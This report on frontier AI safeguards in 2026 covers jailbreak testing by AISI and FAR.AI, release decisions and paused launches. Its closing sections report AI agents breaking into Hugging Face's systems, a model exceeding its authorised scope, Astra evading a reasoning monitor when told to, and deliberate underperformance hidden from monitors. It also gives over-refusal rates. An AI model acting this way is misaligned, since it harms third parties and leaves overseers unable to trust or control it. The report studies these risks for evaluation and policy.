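Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum's framework covers only safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's scale is also limited to cyber misuse, and no comparable scale for biology appears to exist. Testers can measure how broad a biological jailbreak is, with methods including FAR.AI's threshold and the question counts in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties. But none of these methods measures how much the answers would add to what someone could already do with a search engine and other models.

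*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug bounty company 0DIN, scores jailbreaks of any kind out of ten, but this general formula does not solve the problem of telling universal jailbreaks from narrow ones. The formula gives a weight of 30% each to the share of subjects the technique can be adapted to and the fidelity of the output, 25% to the share of vendors affected and 15% to the share of models affected. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95.

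The formula has no term for how much a jailbreak adds to what a user can do. A technique that made every model repeat textbook facts could score close to ten, while one that got a single model to give an expert team the one answer they lacked would score much lower.

Two of Anthropic's axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, would be hard to apply to biology. To measure capability gain in cyber, a tester can run an exploit and compare the result with what a scanner finds. In biology, a tester would need to know whether an answer works in a laboratory, and the results of the one large trial of novices were consistent with models making them anywhere from less successful to more than twice as successful. Ease of weaponization would also mean something different, because in biology most of the effort comes after the model has answered.

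## April to August 2026: universal jailbreaks are found and the models are released

The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 was narrow. Between April and July, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released both to the public. The US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol in stages but did not order OpenAI to withdraw either model.

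### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI could not check

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the launch. In six hours of expert work, its team found a jailbreak that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted on its own over many steps, as it would in a real attack. OpenAI disclosed this in the model's system card. It then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration fault in the version it gave AISI prevented the testers from checking whether the final setup worked.

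OpenAI had some other evidence that it did. Outside red-teamers had attacked the safeguards in separate campaigns, and the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from their work. This shows that OpenAI could stop attacks it already knew about, but not whether a variation on AISI's technique would still have succeeded.

The results in biology were better. Persistent experts could get harmful answers from the model itself, but a separate classifier caught the jailbreaks that mattered most.

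GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyber attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 had been publicly available for at least six weeks by the time officials acted against Fable 5 on 12 June.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's staged release

OpenAI's next model family consisted of Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Before the launch, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Zvi's *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI as saying that the preview would test whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, as well as whether the safeguards stopped misuse.

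The general release followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rates all three models High in both cyber and biology, and none Critical. Sol completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the result puts Sol at roughly the level of the model that Anthropic had declined to sell three months earlier.

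OpenAI had also made the safeguards stricter, and it estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Sol and Terra also have a classifier that monitors the model's internal activity, like the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. If the classifier detects signs that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops showing text to the user until a second check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

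### What the testers found

OpenAI's system card describes three sets of attempts to jailbreak these safeguards. FAR.AI made a fourth set in the week of 13 July, after the general release.

| Who tested Sol | Effort and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by automated search | More than 700,000 hours of processor time across several search methods | The best universal jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's changes |
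| Four private firms | More than a month, with a view of the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts | Weaknesses that OpenAI says it dealt with before launch |
| AISI | Several rounds, with the same view and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| FAR.AI | About 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques, tried on four companies' models | No universal jailbreak |

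Some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and developed exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one by the launch. AISI still expected that more red-teaming would turn up similar jailbreaks.

This account comes from OpenAI, and AISI had published no separate post on Sol's safeguards by late October. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a result that embarrassed it, so what the summary includes is probably reliable, but it omits the number of rounds and how long each one took. A last round that took much longer than the first would be good evidence that the fixes were working.

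The jailbreaks did not seem to make the model worse at hacking either. AISI saw no apparent loss on public tests of offensive cyber skill. OpenAI tested its own best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cyber tasks, with blocking switched off, and Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, by contrast, jailbreaks had cut the model's science score by a third or more. Developers therefore can't assume that a jailbreak will make a model less useful to an attacker.

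### Why OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable

OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, including Sol, and aims to ensure that an attacker "would need to spend considerable time and effort" to find one. AISI's testers found them "often within hours", which is hard to reconcile with that aim, even allowing for the testers' inside knowledge. The decision to release Sol therefore also had to rest on other grounds.

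The most important was the model's limited ability. OpenAI tested Sol on widely used, hardened software with a large computing budget. Sol ran for days at a time and found promising flaws, but never produced a working exploit of critical severity. OpenAI's threat model focuses on three disasters: a break-in to industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Groups that might attempt these lack enough skill, staff, equipment and money, and OpenAI judged that Sol did not necessarily remove those limits where targets were well defended.

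Less spectacular attacks remain possible. Irregular, a security firm that tested Sol for OpenAI, gave it 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19. One flaw it found let users with read-only access to a widely used database change or delete its data. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, so Sol added less than the total suggests. Still, anyone who knew of such a flaw could use it against many organisations.

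OpenAI also relies on the length of a serious cyber attack, which it says takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would rise exponentially with the number of exchanges. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material in a deliberately difficult test. If each miss were independent, the chance of five dangerous steps in a row getting through would be about 0.03% (0.194^5), which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

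With a universal jailbreak, the monitor's misses are no longer independent, because a method that got past it once will probably do so again. The calculation is therefore a good reason to worry less about narrow jailbreaks, but little reason to worry less about the universal ones AISI kept finding. OpenAI says this is why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI's remaining defense is to detect jailbreaks and fix them. It runs its automated search continuously, keeps a team on call to respond to new jailbreaks, and can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits together. An ordinary attacker would not see the monitor's reasoning, so a search that took AISI hours might take an outsider days and set off more warnings. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say how long experts as skilled as AISI's would need with an ordinary account.

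OpenAI argues that broad access does more good than harm for now, because current models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them against hardened targets. It expects this advantage to narrow. The slow patching of the flaws that Mythos Preview found is a reason for caution, because finding a flaw helps defenders only once it is fixed.

Together, these are decent grounds for releasing a model at Sol's level. They depend more on Sol's limited capabilities than on its safeguards, so OpenAI could not have used them to justify releasing a model that produced critical exploits by itself.

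### A different choice in biology

OpenAI's reasoning about biology is similar. It expects an attacker to need help over many steps, which frequent refusals or a ban would interrupt.

Tests of the safeguards gave mixed results. In OpenAI's tests, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biological material. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts after its limited release, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The two tests used different questions and may have set different thresholds for what should be blocked, so SecureBio's result does not prove that OpenAI's is wrong, but it suggests that Sol answered some questions that other developers' safeguards would have stopped.

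Sol also refused legitimate biology questions less often. It responded correctly to 99% of SecureBio's safe prompts. Without the classifiers, it avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of OpenAI's harmless advanced biology questions, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but its score on the most dangerous category fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. During the same weeks, Anthropic was redirecting almost every biology question for Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anyone Anthropic turned away, whether a legitimate researcher or someone intending harm, could take the question to OpenAI.

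### Whether universal jailbreaks are getting harder to find

At the end of 2025, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours within six months. That rise did not continue in the 2026 results. GPT-5.5 took six hours, and Sol often took a matter of hours.

These numbers are a poor basis for inferring a trend. Davies's team had already found large differences between subject areas on the same model. Cyber safeguards are newer than biological ones, and they have to allow a lot of legitimate work that looks like an attack. The recent trend in biology is better, because testers needed longer to break Anthropic's newer classifiers, though the evidence is thin.

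The attackers have improved as well. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time to jailbreak depends on both attack and defence, so if testers with better tools still need six or seven hours, the defences must have improved too.

The same number of hours spent on a jailbreak also now gives an attacker a more capable model. An attacker who spends six hours on a universal jailbreak of a 2026 model may get a system that can complete an attack AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, and can then use it again on another target. To keep the danger constant, developers would have to make jailbreaks harder at least as fast as they make models more capable.

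### How FAR.AI found nothing where AISI always succeeded

FAR.AI wanted a measure outsiders could use to compare companies' safeguards. Its researchers collected known jailbreaks, broke them into parts and used software to recombine the parts. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the researchers chose some combinations at random and others with an in-house expert's help. They tried roughly 1,500 of these attacks on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

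The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) records 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. It estimates the cost of finding one at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For cyber alone, the cost for Grok was $24. FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,000 for Fable 5 and Sol, which withstood every attack.

The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold for some models. With those included, the total for Grok and Gemini is in the hundreds.

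These results are compatible with AISI's. FAR.AI's toolkit tries combinations of mostly existing techniques, which the best-funded developers have had time to study and block. AISI's experts invent new techniques, and they can see why an attempt failed, change it and try again. When testing Sol, they could also read the monitor's reasoning. By the time FAR.AI tested Sol, OpenAI had spent more than a month fixing what AISI and the private firms had found.

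If the 1,500 attacks had been a random sample of everything the toolkit could produce, finding no success would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.2% (1 in 500) of its attacks work. That estimate wouldn't cover attacks that the toolkit can't produce, including any of AISI's that don't use the toolkit's building blocks. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back and says that having no universal jailbreak on its list does not certify a model as secure.

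The two tests apply to different attackers. Somebody who copies techniques from public forums will probably fail against Fable 5 or Sol and succeed against Grok. A team with AISI's skill can be expected to break any of them, given time. The second result matters more to a release decision if the main concern is states or professional criminal groups, and the first matters more if the concern is the far larger number of people with bad intentions but no special skill. This distinction no longer holds if an expert shares a universal jailbreak, because unskilled attackers can then use it too.

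### The objection that attackers can go elsewhere

A critic of restriction could accept the whole case against weak safeguards and still think that holding back one model is pointless. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can spend $24 on Grok instead, or download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. On this view, the restriction inconveniences honest customers and barely slows anyone else.

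The evidence on open-weight models strongly supports this objection. Their safeguards are weak. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. It seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but that matters little because users can run their own copy and remove the protections.

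Open-weight models are also close behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, based on two results. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and almost seven months behind on the simulated company attack, where it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

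Price is not an obstacle for attackers. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and was due to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI jointly compared it with the strongest American models, run with their safeguards switched off, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The figure for the American models in the first row below comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

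| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards exploits for known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step company attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. It completed every step of the company attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. That rate is far below Sol's 7 in 10, but a person who controls a copy of the model can keep trying. Kimi averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6 in February.

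### What a few months of delay are worth

The best reply to the objection, also found in the table, is that the newest ability was not available elsewhere, so safeguards on it still limited what attackers could do. An attacker who settled for Kimi K3 in July would have had a model that could not produce any exploits of the most serious kind on a set of flaws where the leading American models averaged 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so that gap is roughly what the attacker would have gained from a universal jailbreak of one of them.

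AISI avoided predicting how long this would last. Its estimate of the lag compares open models with closed ones released up to February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had recorded, and it did not know whether open models would match them as quickly. In a later Anthropic test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked the Chrome browser about as well as Mythos Preview, which suggests that at least one open model made a similar jump within the year.

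A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to prepare. When a company fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April, the fix works against every later model, open or closed. AISI describes the gap as a short window to prepare, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. The delay does little for organisations that rarely update their systems.

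A restriction therefore becomes less valuable as other models gain the same abilities. Blocking Fable 5 from doing what no other model can do gives defenders time, but when GLM-5.2 will do the same task for $6, a block mostly sends people to GLM-5.2. Developers should loosen safeguards on abilities that have become common. A developer that keeps adding blocks without removing any will end up protecting little while burdening its customers more and more.

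Commercial models with weaker safeguards are an easier problem than open-weight models. FAR.AI says every weakness it found in Grok and Gemini belongs to a known class with a known defence that other developers already use. Its proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires only those defences, and governments could make it a condition of buying AI services. Attackers would then have fewer weakly guarded commercial models to choose from. Such a standard could not constrain people who have already downloaded a model's parameters.

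It is also unclear how far this applies to biology. AISI warns that its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities. In biology, a developer of an open-weight model can try to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. AISI tested this method on models that work with proteins and reported in October that it was effective and selective, but that further training might restore what the developer had removed. If open-weight models lag further behind in biology than in cyber, restrictions there would protect the public for longer.

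### What the blocks cost defenders

Strict cyber safeguards mostly burden security professionals. Attackers are a tiny share of the people who ask a model about software flaws, so even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate users than attackers. If 100 of every 100,000 cyber requests come from attackers, a classifier that blocks 80% of those and 1% of the rest would stop 80 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones.

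OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's stricter safeguards can create friction for harmless users, and it lets people whose requests are blocked in ChatGPT or Codex retry them on a less capable model. It calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" because its systems may flag valuable defensive work. While OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.5, its outside advisers on cyber risk argued that many kinds of authorised searches for software flaws should stay available, as long as users worked only on their own software, on open-source code or in a laboratory, and produced only material useful for defence. This advice is hard to build into a classifier because a classifier can seldom determine who owns the software.

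Trusted access is meant to solve this. OpenAI's programme gives verified users more help with work such as analysing malicious software and checking that patches work. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models. The programme helps only people who know about it, qualify and have time to apply. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library may not hear of it until the model refuses to examine a bug.

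Defenders blocked by a restriction can turn to an open-weight model, as attackers can, but it will be less capable. In July, they had to do without the exploits that Kimi K3 could not write, which a defender may need to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix. A restriction hinders both attackers and blocked defenders more when the gap in ability between the restricted and open-weight models is wider. Developers can reduce the harm to defenders without helping attackers only by getting better at distinguishing between them.

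In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with updated versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* kept the High ratings in cyber and biology and the same safeguards.

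## August to December 2026: Critical cyber ability, blocked features and paused releases

OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-5.6 Sol largely by the limits of the model's abilities, but it could not use that argument for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself.

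OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's parameters. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing, so that staff could interrupt risky activity. The partial pause was consistent with OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, because it had not yet rated Astra Critical.

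OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test. It paused the training to isolate its training systems better, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Astra had no part in the break-in. The pause was a response to models acting without permission, not to jailbreaks.

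### The evidence for the Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The most direct evidence came from Astra's attacks on real software, which OpenAI's own experts supervised. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the experts gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and standard research tools. They watched for safety problems and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents at once.

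After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

Automated tests also showed a large advance over Sol. In one, the models had to work out what 19 programs did without seeing their source code. The programs were privately developed, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Given four attempts at each task, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%. Android Central reported that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for 869 known flaws.

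The security firm Irregular, which had also tested Sol, got less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by producing exploits for "many" hardened systems, but the company describes Astra defeating only two, the browser and the operating system. The other way is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal, and the browser attack comes closer to meeting that test. The rating therefore involved some judgement. OpenAI had reason to lean towards the higher level, because longer runs or better tools might reveal abilities that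 its tests had missed, and the rating committed it to stronger safeguards.

### What the public version refuses

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The monitoring system blocks ordinary users from running large-scale automated searches for software flaws and from developing attacks that chain several exploits. The model also refuses most dual-use cyber work for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

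Verified defenders can get more help through Daybreak Blue, a level of trusted access. In OpenAI's tests, the public version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version. For authorised attack exercises, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue users could complete every task in the test of finding, analysing and patching flaws. But they got full help with only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work, much of which falls outside what the programme is meant to allow.

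A small software company without Daybreak access can therefore ask Astra to review its code, but will almost never get a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

A jailbreak could restore the blocked functions. OpenAI is also taking steps to keep organisations and countries it considers high risk from getting trusted access.

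### What the jailbreak tests found

OpenAI's framework does not specify how much jailbreak resistance a model needs, so the company's leaders had to judge whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, of which OpenAI published only a summary.

Even without classifiers, Astra refuses far more jailbreak attempts than Sol. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. The result is still encouraging, since half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

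OpenAI then attacked the model with all its safeguards on. One measured part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours of computing on an A100, an AI chip. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, but searches for new techniques found some that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations and is still testing them, but does not disclose how many techniques it found, how long each took or whether any was universal.

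Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first checks whether a technique unlocks forbidden content, then how much of the model's ability survives. For cyber, it measures that ability by exploit writing. This is a sensible choice for the worst attacks, but it could miss a jailbreak that mainly helps with other stages, such as scouting a network.

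In SecureBio's tests of the biological safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. The share of harmful requests that got through roughly halved, but the share of harmless requests that Astra refused rose almost fivefold.

OpenAI's published account of jailbreak testing does not include any attempt by AISI to break Astra's safeguards, although AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks of both GPT-5.5 and Sol. AISI did test how well overseers can follow Astra's reasoning, but that test does not measure resistance to jailbreaks. The public evidence suggests that Astra is harder to jailbreak than Sol, but it does not show how long Astra would withstand AISI's experts.

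### How access has changed since

OpenAI first gave Daybreak access to Astra to a limited set of organisations, which initially faced the same cyber safeguards as everyone else. It planned to admit more organisations and individuals in phases and to loosen the safeguards as its checks on users improved.

On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for cyber, not Critical, and gave them the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 models. Sol refused 79.8% of requests on the cyber jailbreak test and Luna 87.5%, compared with 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's scores reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model for security work, which it also rated Critical.

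### Anthropic's paused releases

Anthropic went further than blocking features. In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed that it had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. He explained that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

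Amodei did not name the models in this passage or say when the pause began. He also did not define the standard, for example by how long a universal jailbreak should take to find, or say whether the classifiers had fallen short in biology, cyber or both. The pause was to last until the classifiers improved, and he did not report that they had, so it was probably still in force on 30 November.

The pause did not cover every new model that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company may have started the pause after that date, or applied it only to more capable models. Fable 5.2 could even have been one of the delayed launches, released once Anthropic had improved its classifiers enough for that model.

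Amodei's essay covers two other delays, which had different reasons.

| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers were not good enough at stopping misuse | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not given |
| Pretraining of its next model | Better protection against theft of the model's parameters, and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

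The six-week delay affected a model that was nowhere near release. It had not started pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Johnson wrongly describes the delay as a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, could give the same impression. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly treats the delay and the pause in releases as separate decisions.

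The pretraining delay and the paused releases also had different causes. No incident prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic chose to meet a higher standard first and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It paused the releases because it had found a specific weakness in its protection against misuse.

Amodei called the delays to commercial release and internal use costly. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, so a short delay can use up much of a company's lead. In October he had written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. The pause on releases applies the same condition Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview in April.

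### How people reacted

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the pretraining delay, because the company set both the original date and the standard for resuming. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepted that there probably was a delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The paused releases are even harder to check, because Anthropic has named neither the models nor the dates.

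Outside evaluators could partly answer this objection. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. If their terms allow it, they could confirm which launches the company held back and how the classifiers had performed. However, Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his Substack that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access this phrase implies, partly to protect their trade secrets.

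Mowshowitz supported Amodei's proposals for independent audits and outside evaluators, but thought Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" for the systems it hopes to build. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, similarly called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. He estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. This estimate is of little use for judging the release pause, which keeps an existing model from attackers until its safeguards are better.

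Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. Nolan places the announcement in the context of growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been among the company's closest allies.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block both the commercial release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Without such a process in June, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 within hours. Lifland supports giving the government this blocking power but expects officials will still have to make contested judgements, because nobody can yet measure the risks precisely.

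Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to slow AI development. Amodei is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack safeguards that match their capabilities than about limiting computing power for AI research, because blocking would give developers a reason to make their models safer. Lifland prefers limiting computing power. For jailbreaks, Amodei's approach has the clearer advantage, since a company could release its model sooner by improving its classifiers. But someone must be able to judge when the classifiers are good enough, and Anthropic has not published the standard it applied to its own.

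### Gemini 4 Argon

Google also restricted initial access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September, 9to5Google reported. Google's reason is harder to establish than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It may have feared misuse, since its framework requires a safety case before the general release of its most dangerous models. But companies also limit launches because they are short of computing power or want to try a product on a few customers first, so the restriction is weak evidence that Google was worried about jailbreaks.

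### Misuse by users and misbehaviour by models

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This problem is unrelated to jailbreaks. Suppose a company asks a model to test the security of one of its own servers, and the model also breaks into a supplier's network. The user is honest and the request is legitimate, so neither better resistance to jailbreaks nor stricter vetting of users would have prevented the break-in.

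Amodei makes the same distinction in his essay. He argues that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them, while the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a decoy that the model could attack instead of solving the problem. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoy in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to exceed its instructions, but it does not show whether Astra would resist a user who wants it to attack something, because a model can do well at one and badly at the other.

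Withholding a model from the public also protects much better against misuse than against misbehaviour by the model itself. Outsiders can jailbreak a withheld model only if they steal it. But a model that exceeds its instructions can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. To address that risk, the developer has to improve the model's training, isolate it from other systems and limit its use by employees, as Anthropic did with one of its models.

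The remedies overlap because an attacker and a misbehaving model may try to do the same thing, such as break into a network. OpenAI therefore runs two kinds of monitor on Astra. One checks users' requests and the model's answers for misuse. The other checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond what the user asked. This second monitor can pause or end a conversation, though in some parts of OpenAI's API it can only send an alert. Both monitors can interrupt honest users, and OpenAI warns that this may happen during long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

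A stronger model makes both problems harder. OpenAI gave its models 22 targets that resembled software in its internal systems, and Astra broke into 10 of them, compared with 1 for Sol. The same skills that would help an attacker could therefore help a model escape a test environment.

Astra can also control its written reasoning better than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the reasoning missed many of Astra's attacks once the model knew about the monitor. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

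In many of these tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. A malicious user with a working jailbreak could give the same instruction, so a weakness in monitoring for misbehaviour may also help people misuse the model. OpenAI's misuse monitor has the advantage of being able to read the user's request, whereas the researchers deliberately hid their instructions from the monitors in these tests.

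Hidden reasoning could also make it harder to decide which safeguards a model needs. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. Astra did this only when instructed, but if a future model did it unprompted, its developer might wrongly conclude that it was below a capability threshold and release it with safeguards too weak against jailbreaks.
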